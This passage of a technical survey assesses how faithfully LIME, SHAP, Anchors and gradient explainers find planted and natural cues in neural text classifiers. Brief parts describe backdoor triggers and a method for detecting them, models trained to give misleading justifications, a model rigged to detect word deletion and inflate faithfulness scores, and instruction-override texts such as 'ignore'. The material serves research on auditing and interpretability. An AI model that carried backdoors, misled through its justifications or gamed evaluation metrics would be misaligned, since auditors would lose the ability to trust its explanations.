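The theorem is about the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved than the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on neural networks for five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME did much better than chance on some tabular tasks but not on images. None of the data was text, and this version of LIME made small random changes to numbers instead of deleting words, so the results aren't evidence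 for or against using LIME on language models.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents another impossibility result, which requires only one group of correlated features in an otherwise very simple function. One score per feature cannot represent such a function, but scores for groups of features can. This suggests that an auditor looking for cues made of several words should use an explainer that can score the words together.

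Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly about the feature. In their example, a feature can vary by 5%, and the user wants to know whether this ever changes the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the feature does, their formula implies that five random queries detect a sensitive model at least 92% of the time. When ten features vary together, detecting a sensitive model more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 queries. Words are simpler because each is either present or absent, so an auditor can test one suspected word in a given text with a single extra query. If ten words might act in combination, testing every combination takes 1,024 versions of the text.

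## Experiments with planted cues in neural text classifiers

To measure how well explainers work on trained neural networks, researchers insert *planted cues*, so that they know what the model relies on. LIME almost always finds a single-word cue, both in BERT and in newer models that follow a rule in their instructions. It often misses part of a two-word cue, and it does badly when any one of three words is enough to produce the prediction. There is no known planted-cue test of Anchors on a language model.

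### Networks with partly known reasons

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, objected that linear regressions and decision trees may be too simple to represent the networks people want to explain. They tested explainers on a neural network that rates beers from written reviews. One part of the network selects a few words, and another part computes the rating from those words alone. The unselected words should contribute nothing, unless the network uses its selection as a code, for example by selecting "very" whenever a review contains "very good". To exclude such codes, the researchers kept only reviews in which the network, given just the selected words, selected all of them again. They also required at least one clearly relevant word, meaning one whose removal changed the rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only about 12% of the aroma reviews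 met both conditions.

LIME ranked an unselected word first in 4% of the remaining reviews for appearance, 15% for aroma and 3% for palate (taste and feel in the mouth). In 14% to 32% of the reviews, it ranked at least one unselected word above a clearly relevant one. In one review, the only relevant word behind the palate rating was "gorgeous", which usually describes how a beer looks, but LIME ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest. An auditor would probably have accepted "mouthfeel" as a sensible reason for a palate rating and missed the classifier's questionable reliance on "gorgeous".

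These figures may overstate LIME's errors. When LIME deletes "gorgeous", the network may select "mouthfeel" instead, so "mouthfeel" can affect the ratings of the altered copies even if it had no effect on the original rating. Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that their test is designed for explainers that look for a sufficient set of words, and LIME was designed for a different purpose. They classify Anchors as an explainer of this kind but did not test it.

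In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) planted rules by changing labels but not texts. They picked two words at random, found the training reviews that contained both, and gave all those reviews the label that had been less common among them. They then trained several kinds of classifier on the altered data and kept those that agreed with the rule on at least 90% of the affected reviews. A faithful explanation of a prediction that follows the rule should rank the two words first.

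On logistic regression, Sippy and colleagues found no significant difference between LIME, SHAP and a greedy method that repeatedly removes the most influential word. In Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 check on sparse linear models, LIME clearly beat a greedy procedure. Neither linear test would have given an auditor a reason to choose the greedy method, yet it recovered more of the planted words than LIME or SHAP on most of Sippy and colleagues' black-box models. Those models were random forests, boosted trees and simple neural networks that ignored word order, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about language models.

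### Tokens that fix the label

Bastings and colleagues ran the most detailed planted-cue test of LIME on a language model. They invented tokens that did not occur in the data, such as "zeroa" and "onea", and used them to build three kinds of cue:

- **Single token:** "zeroa" always means label 0, and "onea" always means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "zeroa" and "onea" have these meanings only if a particular third token is also in the text.
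- **Ordered pair:** if both tokens are in the text, the one that comes first determines the label.

Bastings and colleagues illustrate the ordered pair with the sentence "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which gets label 0 (negative) despite its praise. If only "zeroa" is inserted, the sentence keeps its original label.

The researchers used three datasets: short sentences from film reviews (SST2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They enlarged each dataset by 20% by adding texts with a planted cue. For the two-token cues, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a model could not succeed by reacting to one token alone. They then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word.

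Tests confirmed that the models had learned the cues. On texts in which the cue determined every label, the models trained with the cues scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at those results would hardly have noticed the cues.

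The cue may not be the most important part of every text. If a glowing review also contains a planted token that signals the positive label, the praise alone might produce the same prediction, and an explainer that highlighted the praise would not be wrong. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with test texts in which the cue contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

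### How often LIME found the tokens

The researchers scored each explanation by its precision. For a single-token cue, this is the share of texts in which the explainer ranked the planted token first. For a two-token cue, it is the average share of the top two places that went to the planted tokens. These are LIME's results on BERT with 3,000 altered copies and "UNK" as the replacement:

| Cue | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
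|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Token in context | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Ordered pair | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

For single tokens, LIME did about as well as in its best checks on linear models. The scores for two-token cues are worse than they look, because LIME would score 0.5 by always finding one token and never the other. A precision of 0.59 means LIME ranked both tokens at the top in at most 59% of the comments. If it always found at least one of them, it found both in only 18%. Across all of these comments, a reader would have to go down to 77th place on average to see both tokens, far below the ten words that LIME displays.

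An odd word at the top of the list gives an auditor a reason to run more tests, even if it is only one of the two tokens. But adding that token alone to other texts would not change their labels, so the auditor might conclude that the highlight was a mistake.

LIME's precision also depended on the number of copies. With 100 copies instead of 3,000, it fell from 1.00 to 0.67 for single tokens in the toxicity data and from 0.71 to 0.44 for ordered pairs in IMDB. With 1,000 copies, it was within 0.03 of the result for 3,000 in every test. The Interpreto toolkit's default of 100 copies may therefore be too low for an audit, although that toolkit also explains a different output.

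The best replacement for removed words depended on the data. For the "tokens in context" cue on SST2, precision was 0.88 with "UNK", 0.62 with BERT's mask symbol and 0.63 with deletion, LIME's default. On IMDB, all three methods gave nearly the same result for this cue. Bastings and colleagues suspect that "UNK" often works better because it appears when BERT is trained on the task, while the mask symbol never does. This fits Hase and colleagues' argument that a model's output can be arbitrary when the input contains a symbol that was absent from its training.

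All of these figures come from one training run per model, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

### An explainer that passes on one network and fails on another

Bastings and colleagues also tested explainers that reduce a token's derivatives to a single score. Two of these are *gradient times input*, which takes the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding, and *gradient length*, which takes the length of the gradient vector. The table shows the range of precisions across the three datasets, with LIME at the same settings as before.

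| Explainer | LSTM, single token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, single token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Gradient length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

Gradient times input found all the single-token cues in the LSTM but missed most of them in BERT on two of the three datasets. Gradient length was the best method for BERT but often failed on the LSTM. A method that worked on one neural network therefore did not always work on another, even with the same datasets and cues.

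The comparison looks even worse for known-weight checks, because a developer who used one to choose between the two methods would pick gradient times input, which does badly on BERT. In a linear classifier, the derivative with respect to a word's TF-IDF value is the word's weight, so gradient times input equals the word's contribution to the score and would pass the check perfectly. Gradient length would give only the size of the weight. In the review that contains "good" twice and "refund" once, it would rank "refund" first because 0.9 is larger than 0.8.

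This is strong evidence against a general rule that explainers which work on linear models also work on language models. It is weaker evidence about LIME, which does not use derivatives and found single tokens in both networks. The test also favoured gradient length, because it measured only which tokens ranked highest, not whether they counted for or against the prediction.

Small changes to a method can matter as much as the choice of method. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, studied ways of finding cues in training data. Bastings and colleagues report that the explainers in that study ranked a planted token in SST2 first only 12% to 13% of the time, and they blame this on averaging the derivatives into one score. In their own tests on BERT, averaging the derivatives found single tokens in about 40% of the texts,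 while using the length of the vector of the same derivatives found them in 99%.

### Rules that need one word, or all of them

The version of BERT that Bastings and colleagues used has 109 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested explainers on much larger *decision models*, which answer a question by returning a probability for each of several fixed options, without writing any text. Five of these models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, had to judge from harmless medical notes how urgently the patient needed care.

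Each planted cue was a rule in the question. For example, one rule required the model to classify a note as "immediate" if it mentioned the code word "velvet", whatever the symptoms. There were 86 such cases, of six types. The smallest model followed 34% of the rules and the largest 97%. Delaunay then explained predictions by the four models with up to nine billion parameters, using only cases in which the model had followed the rule.

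The next table gives the share of code words that each explainer ranked at the top. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that fits a linear model to altered copies of the text, as LIME does, but weights the copies differently.

| Rule | Predictions explained | LIME | Deleting one word at a time | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One code word, any capitalisation | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
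| One code word, with a decoy in the note | 24 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Both of two code words | 26 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Either of two code words | 28 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Any of three code words | 28 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

LIME's score is nearly perfect when a rule has one code word or requires both of two. LIME also did well on the decoys, never ranking an inactive word above the one that triggered the rule. But when one code word can replace another, deleting a single word changes almost nothing, which explains why the one-word deletions do badly. LIME deletes many words at once, so in principle it should do better, yet it missed over 40% of the code words when any one of three was enough to trigger the rule.

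The mathematics of LIME may explain this. In a long text, with the original software's default bandwidth, each code word gets a coefficient of about 0.37 if either of two is enough, but only about 0.17 if any of three is. Altered copies that lack all three words make up only about 7% of the total weight, and only those copies show that the words matter. With unlimited copies, the code words would still rank first, but with fewer copies, random errors in the other words' coefficients can easily hide a coefficient of 0.17. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which would be one third for each of the three words.

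Delaunay's data support the idea that LIME's estimates were noisy. On ten other texts, LIME's rankings from 512 copies correlated at only about 0.79 with its rankings from 1,024 copies. Running LIME with many more copies might therefore remove much of the error, and this would be easy to test.

The predictions are few and not independent. With four models and two questions per note, 28 predictions could come from as few as four notes. A random ranking scored 0.41 on the rules with three code words but zero on those with two interchangeable words, which also suggests that the results depend on a few texts. The pattern across rules agrees with the theory, but the exact percentages may not hold for other notes.

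### Probabilities and log odds

Delaunay also tested whether explainers can tell the rules apart. A list of important words does not reveal whether a model needs both of them or only one. To find out, one can compare the model's outputs with both words, with each word alone and with neither:

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

If the model needs both words, this is ideally 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If either word alone is enough, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over copies of the text that keep different sets of the other words.

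Because of saturation, the probabilities may barely differ, so Delaunay also calculated the index from log odds, which magnify small differences near 1. This is how often the index recovered the rule on each scale:

| Rule | Probabilities | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two code words | 82.1% | 100% |
| Any of three code words | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Both of two code words | 100% | 92.0% |

Log odds helped a great deal with interchangeable words but did slightly worse when the model needed both words. Most outputs are close to zero when it needs both, and log odds magnify small differences there too. Comparing only copies that lack one or both words of a pair, with the rest of the note intact, recovered 3.6% of the three-word rules on either scale. These deletions rarely reveal anything because the third code word is still there to support the prediction.

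KernelSHAP had already ranked every code word at the top when it explained probabilities, so the table is not evidence that log odds are necessary for finding a cue. Switching to log odds mattered for working out how the words combine, which affects the next step of an audit. If either word alone is enough, removing one of them from the training data will not fix the model.

On other tasks, the choice between explaining the raw score and explaining the probability also affected which words ranked highest. Bastings and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to BERT, with the mask symbol as the reference input. For single-token cues in the toxicity data, precision was 0.70 with the raw score and 0.28 with the probability. With plain gradients, the choice made little difference.

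Delaunay observed a similar effect in texts that try to override a model's instructions. Typical command words such as "ignore" took 23% of the top places when KernelSHAP explained log odds and 9% when it explained probabilities. Deleting one word at a time gave them 33%. A person would expect the model to use these words, but nobody planted them to make the model rely on them, so the percentages do not directly measure faithfulness.

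### Where deletion scores and plausible answers mislead

Most recent comparisons of explainers on large language models do not use planted cues. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares LIME with other methods on six models by removing each method's highest-ranked words and by related measures. Delaunay used both planted cues and measures of this kind, so we can check whether the two approaches agree.

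LIME and KernelSHAP hardly differ on ordinary texts. Delaunay took 100 texts and measured how far the smallest model's probability fell, on average, when the highest-ranked words were missing. On natural language inference with three possible answers, the fall was 0.663 for LIME's words, 0.658 for KernelSHAP's and 0.195 for randomly ranked words. An auditor relying on these scores would miss the difference that appeared on the rules with three interchangeable code words, where LIME found 57% of the words and KernelSHAP found all of them. The ordinary texts may have contained fewer interchangeable cues. If so, a good deletion score on typical texts is little help to an auditor who worries about an unusual cue.

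The deletion score did show the difference on the planted rules themselves. With three interchangeable code words, deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.44, compared with 0.62 for KernelSHAP. The score can therefore detect such errors, but only if the test texts contain the kind of cue that causes them.

Delaunay's clinical test has a different weakness. It uses 300 artificial emergency cases, each with one or two medical findings that determine its urgency. A third also contain an alarming but irrelevant sentence, such as one about a worried family. Among cases the smallest model classified correctly, about half of LIME's top words came from the medical findings, compared with a third for a random ranking. In cases with an alarming sentence, that sentence supplied 13% of LIME's top words, about half the share in a random ranking.

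These results are encouraging only if the model ignored the alarming sentences. Delaunay knew which words *should* determine the answer but not which words the model used, and the model was right in only 64% of all cases. If it had relied on the mention of the worried family, a faithful explainer would have scored worse. The test therefore measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

One case shows how an explanation can point to a possible problem that the score does not reflect. The patient has been "seizing continuously", and a relative insists on immediate treatment. LIME gave "seizing" a coefficient of 0.23 and "insists" −0.01, as one would hope. But it gave 0.10 to "emergency", which occurs only in the neutral phrase "presents to the emergency department". The model may have been using a word that describes the hospital rather than the patient. An auditor could check this by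 replacing "emergency department" with "hospital" in several cases.

### The missing test of Anchors

Bastings and colleagues, Sippy and colleagues, and Delaunay did not test Anchors. The closest experiment is in *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023), which uses loan data and a neural network that can be converted into an equivalent set of rules. For a loan that the network classified as a loss, Anchors returned a rule that did not match the rules the network had applied. The paper concludes that such explainers are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. One mismatch cannot support that conclusion. It does not even prove that the anchor was wrong, because two different rules can each be sufficient for the same prediction.

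The experiment is missing, but we can work out how Anchors should handle the planted cues if its placeholder "UNK" has no effect of its own. Suppose the token "onea" makes a model classify a scathing review as positive. Half the altered copies contain the token, so the empty rule has a precision of about 0.5. Adding "onea" raises it to 1, so Anchors should return the token. If the cue were instead an ordered pair of tokens, the precision would be about 0.25 for the empty rule, 0.5 with one token and 1 with both. Each added token raises the precision, so the word-by-word search should find the pair.

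In a glowing review, by contrast, the praise keeps the prediction positive with or without the token, so Anchors might return a word of praise or an empty rule. This matters for audits because a natural spurious cue predicts the label in the training data, so it usually occurs in texts whose other words support the same label. Anchors would be most likely to reveal the cue in the exceptions, where the cue and the other words support different labels.

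For Delaunay's rules with three interchangeable code words, the empty rule would have a precision of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, below the usual threshold of 0.95. Adding any one of the code words would raise the precision to 1, so Anchors should return one and omit the other two. That is one third of the code words, less than the 57% that LIME found in this test. But if the search worked as intended, Anchors would always give the auditor one correct code word to investigate.

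These predictions assume that a language model treats "UNK" as a gap and follows the planted rule even in a badly damaged text. An experiment on BERT with Bastings and colleagues' data could check both assumptions. It would need separate results for texts where the cue agrees with the content and texts where it does not, since the two should differ greatly.

### Natural cues are weaker and less tidy

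Bastings and colleagues planted tokens that never occurred in the original data, so in the single-token design the token had no other meaning and always predicted the label. Natural cues, such as "gay" in toxicity data or "nobody" in natural language inference, have ordinary meanings and do not always occur with the same label. A model that has learned such a cue probably relies on it more in some texts than in others, and researchers cannot use 100% accuracy to confirm when it relies on the cue.

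Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested a natural cue, the numerical ratings that some IMDB reviewers include in their texts. They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that contained a rating. Deleting the rating changed 9% of the predictions. Replacing it with the most extreme rating for the opposite opinion changed 38%. The model evidently used the ratings, but in most reviews the other words were enough to keep the prediction the same.

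The researchers, who did not test LIME, then checked whether a number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-ranked tokens. It was in 64% of the reviews for a gradient-based explainer and in 78% for Integrated Gradients. At least 40 of the 100 reviews therefore had a highlighted number even though an opposite rating would not have changed the prediction. Those highlights may still be faithful, because a rating can affect the probability without deciding the label. The difference between affecting and deciding hardly arises when a planted token decides every label.

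Delaunay's rules are even further from natural cues, because they were given in the models' instructions, not learned from data. Delaunay altered only the note, not the rule. When a note contained a single code word, removing it lowered the probability of "immediate" from about 0.98 to below 0.01. A dependence learned from biased training data would rarely produce such a sharp change, and it would compete with everything else the model had learned about the task. Success on these rules therefore shows that LIME can detect a large model's strong dependence on a word, which is easier than detecting a slight one.

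Experiments with planted words also do not test cues that are not words, such as syntax or the overlap between two texts. Bastings and colleagues state that anyone interested in such cues would have to repeat the experiment with them. They also scored each explanation by checking only as many top-ranked tokens as the cue contained. An auditor does not know how many tokens a cue contains and has to decide how far down the ranking to look.

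Planted tokens closely resemble one kind of cue, the secret trigger in a *backdoor attack*, where someone deliberately trains a model to give a chosen answer whenever a text contains the trigger. An auditor looking for a backdoor faces nearly the same task as LIME did in the single-token tests, except that the trigger will be absent from almost every text the auditor examines. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) instead prompts the language model to justify its answer and treats a mismatch between the predicted label and the justification as a possible sign of a backdoor. Because an attacker can also train the model to produce misleading justifications, the method also checks whether the quoted evidence supports the prediction and whether the decision stays the same across different parts of the text.

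## Tests on neural classifiers whose cues were not planted

Without planted cues, researchers don't know which words a correct explanation should contain. Many use deletion tests instead, but these favour explainers that also work by deleting words. On detectors of machine-written text, LIME did no better than random at pointing to the right kind of sentence, although it had found nearly every planted single token in BERT. The best evidence that a model relies on a natural cue comes from rewriting texts without it, and some of the cues found this way are not words.

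### Scoring an explanation by deleting words

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, introduced the two most widely used scores. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the probability of the predicted class falls when one deletes the highlighted words, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is how far it falls when one keeps only the highlighted words, so lower is better. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives simple formulas for both:

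$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r),$$

where $m(x)$ is the probability for the full text and $r$ is the set of highlighted words.

The first "Reelpost" classifier adds 3.5 to the score for "excellent" and 3 for the website's tag, and then subtracts 1. It gives the full review a probability of 0.996. Three explanations of two words each would score as follows:

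| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| excellent, Reelpost | 0.996 − 0.269 = 0.727 | 0.996 − 0.996 = 0 |
| excellent, acting | 0.996 − 0.881 = 0.115 | 0.996 − 0.924 = 0.072 |
| acting, plot | 0.996 − 0.996 = 0 | 0.996 − 0.269 = 0.727 |

Replacing the tag with "acting" in the explanation greatly lowers its comprehensiveness but barely changes its sufficiency, because "excellent" alone keeps the probability high. The anchor "excellent" would get the same scores as "excellent, acting", since the classifier ignores "acting". Anchors only looks for a sufficient set of words, so low comprehensiveness doesn't mean it has failed at that task.

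The scores also depend on the number of words deleted. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) therefore averages them over every number of words from none to all. LIME did best of five standard explainers on RoBERTa's predictions for sentences from film reviews, with a comprehensiveness of 0.682 and a sufficiency of 0.033. SHAP scored 0.612 and 0.034, and a random ranking scored 0.218 and 0.212.

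### Tests that resemble the explainer

LIME's lead is less impressive because Zhou and Shah tested explanations by deleting words, which is also how LIME makes its altered copies. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that such a test is circular. If an explanation highlights a single word, the explanation's comprehensiveness equals the importance that the "leave-one-out" explainer gives that word. The test therefore measures how closely two explainers agree, and nobody has shown that either is faithful.

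Ju and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a version of BERT that classifies film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in the prediction. Marg averages over the replacements that BERT predicts are likely. HEDGE keeps the words being scored, replaces all the others with padding, and measures how strongly the kept words support the prediction. Higher scores in the table are better.

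| How the test alters the text | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the most important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces them with BERT's suggestions | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replaces the unimportant words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each explainer scores best on the test that most resembles it, though Marg's lead is small. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare explainers.

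That conclusion seems too strong. How a model reacts to a deletion is a fact about the model, and an explanation that scores no better than random has probably missed something. Zhou and Shah also searched directly for the explanations with the best difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. As expected, these beat LIME's on both scores, but they were also competitive on tests with known answers, which would be surprising if the scores had nothing to do with faithfulness. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) cites an earlier comparison in which comprehensiveness and sufficiency identified faithful explanations better than other measures did.

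Deletion scores are less useful for choosing between two reasonable explainers. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) ranks explainers of BERT by several deletion scores and by its own measure, and the rankings differ. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still calls the consistency of such measures questionable. It cites a case where the explanations that did best on one deletion test scored worst on sufficiency.

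A developer could also manipulate the scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a procedure that detects whether the input is a full text or one with words removed, and changes the model's output accordingly. On a dataset of medical evidence, this raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.66 without changing the model's F1 score. The comprehensiveness of random highlights rose from 0.05 to 0.65, so the score no longer distinguished LIME from random highlights.

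### LIME, SHAP and Anchors on detectors of machine-written text

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) reports one of the few tests of Anchors on neural language models. The researchers explained how three detectors classified 305 answers to questions, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. Two detectors were versions of RoBERTa that were 99% and 92% accurate. The third, DetectGPT, needs no training on labelled examples and was 74% accurate in the reduced form they used to save time.

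With default settings, Anchors often failed to explain a single document within an hour. Schoenegger and colleagues lowered the required precision from 0.95 to 0.75, limited the number of copies per candidate rule to 200, and changed at most 20% of the tokens in each copy. An explanation then took about five minutes for the RoBERTa detectors and fifteen for DetectGPT. These anchors give a much weaker guarantee than the ones in the linear experiments because the required precision was lower and the changes to the text were milder.

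To test faithfulness, the researchers built hybrid documents from randomly chosen human and machine sentences. When a detector labeled a hybrid "machine", they expected the most important word to come from a machine sentence. For Anchors, they counted the share of the anchor's words that came from such sentences. They also masked the ten most important words in the ordinary documents and measured how much accuracy fell among predictions that had been correct.

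| Explainer | Words from the expected kind of sentence | Fall in accuracy after masking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 69.2% | 50.4 |
| Anchors | 58.9% | 28.3 |
| LIME | 54.6% | 46.9 |
| Random | 56.5% | 51.2 |

Masking ten random words impaired the detectors as much as masking the ten words SHAP ranked highest, so this deletion test could not distinguish a good explanation from a random one. The detectors probably respond to the masking itself. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that detectors may use missing words as a cue to who wrote a text.

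The test with hybrid documents is also open to doubt. For the detector with 92% accuracy, random highlights fell in the expected kind of sentence only 48.4% of the time, so the class it predicted supplied slightly less than half of the words. A detector that added up the evidence from individual sentences would more often predict the class that supplied most of the words. The researchers had noticed that detectors tend to classify incoherent text as human writing, and a document of shuffled sentences is incoherent. If incoherence decided the prediction, no word was the right one to highlight. LIME did worst on this detector (40.2%) and better on DetectGPT, where it scored 63.1% and random highlights scored 57.7%.

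Despite these reservations, LIME did far worse here than on planted single tokens, perhaps because a detector may use many small stylistic cues.

LIME and Anchors were also unstable. The researchers explained each document five times and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. LIME scored 0.136, Anchors 0.160 and SHAP 0.695. LIME used only 1,000 altered copies per explanation, or 500 for DetectGPT, and more copies might have raised its agreement. When the researchers changed one token of the document without changing the prediction, LIME's agreement was 0.394. The two LIME figures are probably not comparable, since it would be odd for explanations of slightly different documents to agree more than repeated explanations of the same one.

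In the last test, 36 students with a background in computer science tried to predict the detectors' decisions before and after seeing explanations of similar documents. Each student saw explanations from only one method.

| Explainer | Correct before | Correct after | "I understand why" (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |

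The students liked LIME's explanations best but predicted worse after seeing them. This drop was significant (p = 0.006), while the changes for Anchors and SHAP were not. The test overstates the certainty because it treats all the answers as independent, although only about twelve people gave them. Still, accuracy fell for all three detectors. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the drop may be partly due to LIME listing only ten words, since SHAP scores every word.

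### Association in the data and reliance by the model

An auditor can also test cues without an explainer. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this for text classifiers. GPT-4o, a large language model, reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes cues. It writes each cue as a line of Python code that is true or false for any text, such as a check for whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. A statistical filter keeps the cues that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For the inference dataset MultiNLI, the filter reduced 625 proposed cues to ten.

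None of this shows that a model uses the cue, so the next step is a *counterfactual edit*, a small rewrite that removes the cue and keeps the correct label. GPT-4o rewrites an example until the condition is false, and a second language model checks that the label is still correct. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if the edits lower the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

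They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI three times each. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six, and the verdict on each cue was the same in all three runs. The table shows six of the ten cues. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the cue. The changes are averages in percentage points, apparently for BERT.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Change after edit | BERT | RoBERTa |
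|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | used | used |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | used | used |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | used | used |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | used | not confirmed |
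| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "never" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | used | not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | not confirmed | not confirmed |

The cue in the last row has the strongest association with its label, and 83% of the examples that contain it are contradictions. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses it, and that a high odds ratio therefore does not guarantee reliance. The general point is right, but this cue is a weak example of it. The test had only 27 different examples, and the average fall of 7.4 points is larger than the fall for some cues that passed. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that a test of this size had a 34% chance of detecting such an effect, so BERT may well use the cue.

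The fourth row of the table is better evidence. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same data, in which the odds ratio is 5.39, and tested on the same 78 edited examples. BERT's probability fell significantly, while RoBERTa's hardly changed (p = 0.91). The association in the shared training data therefore can't explain the difference. An auditor who looked only at that data would have reached the same verdict for both models.

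### Length and overlap have no word to highlight

Several of the confirmed cues are relations between the two sentences. Suppose that a model predicts entailment exactly when the sentences share more than two words. It would predict entailment for the premise "The judge behind the singers laughed" and the hypothesis "The singers laughed", which share three words, although it was the judge who laughed. LIME would give positive coefficients to "the", "singers" and "laughed", because removing any of them leaves only two shared words. An auditor could not tell from this list that the words matter because they occur in both sentences, or that any other three shared words would have had the same effect. The list would also look sensible, since it covers the whole hypothesis.

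For a length cue, the highlights would be even less informative. If a model predicts "neutral" whenever the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise, every word of the hypothesis helps equally and every word of the premise counts against the prediction. LIME would spread its coefficients over all of them, so the ten words it lists would be arbitrary. Anchors would have to return enough words of the hypothesis to keep it long, but any such selection would do. Either explanation could be perfectly faithful to the effect of each word and still not reveal the cue, which a line of code comparing the two lengths can state directly.

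This freedom also helps with discovery. Ravuru and Srivastava applied their method to online comments labelled for toxicity, and it recovered six of the eight identity groups that the dataset's creators had marked by hand. The ten single words most strongly associated with a label were all insults and covered none of the eight groups. But they did not run LIME or Anchors, so we don't know how many of the cues they found an auditor would have noticed in those explanations.

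### What the edits leave uncertain

On two sets of film reviews, the statistical filter selected words such as "superb" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. BERT's predictions confirmed none of the five cues that had enough examples in one dataset, and none of the eight in the other. The average changes were 0.26 and 0.67 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because the task is about words of praise and blame.

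BERT's prediction can stay the same after an edit removes "terrible", even if the word had a large effect, because the edit has to leave a negative review negative and the rest of the text still condemns the film. An unchanged prediction therefore doesn't show that BERT ignores the word, and LIME might faithfully highlight it in the same review. An explainer measures whether a word affects the prediction, while a counterfactual edit measures whether the prediction changes when the cue is removed without changing the correct answer. The edit is closer to what an auditor wants to know about a spurious cue.

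It does not show whether a cue is improper, though. In the toxicity data, derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest confirmed effect, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Those words are surely legitimate evidence of toxicity, so someone still has to judge which confirmed cues the model should not use.

Edits can also change more than the cue. A person checked 50 of the accepted edits to inference examples and found that five had not strictly kept the label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the edits changed the correct answer, and a competent model lowered its probability for the original label by 80 points on each, the average would fall by 8 points even if the model did not rely on the cue. That is about the size of the effect for negation words. The five cases were borderline, so the true distortion is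 probably smaller, and it could hardly account for the 15-point effect for overlap.

A single edit also often removes several cues at once. If a comment mentions both race and religion, the measured change is the combined effect of removing both. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one cue at a time from the toxicity data, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT (p = 0.068), although they had passed the joint test.

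Results on HANS independently support the inference cues as a group. HANS is a test set in which the hypothesis repeats words from the premise but often does not follow from it. BERT scored 52.4% on it, barely better than guessing, and 65.0% after retraining designed to reduce reliance on the confirmed cues.

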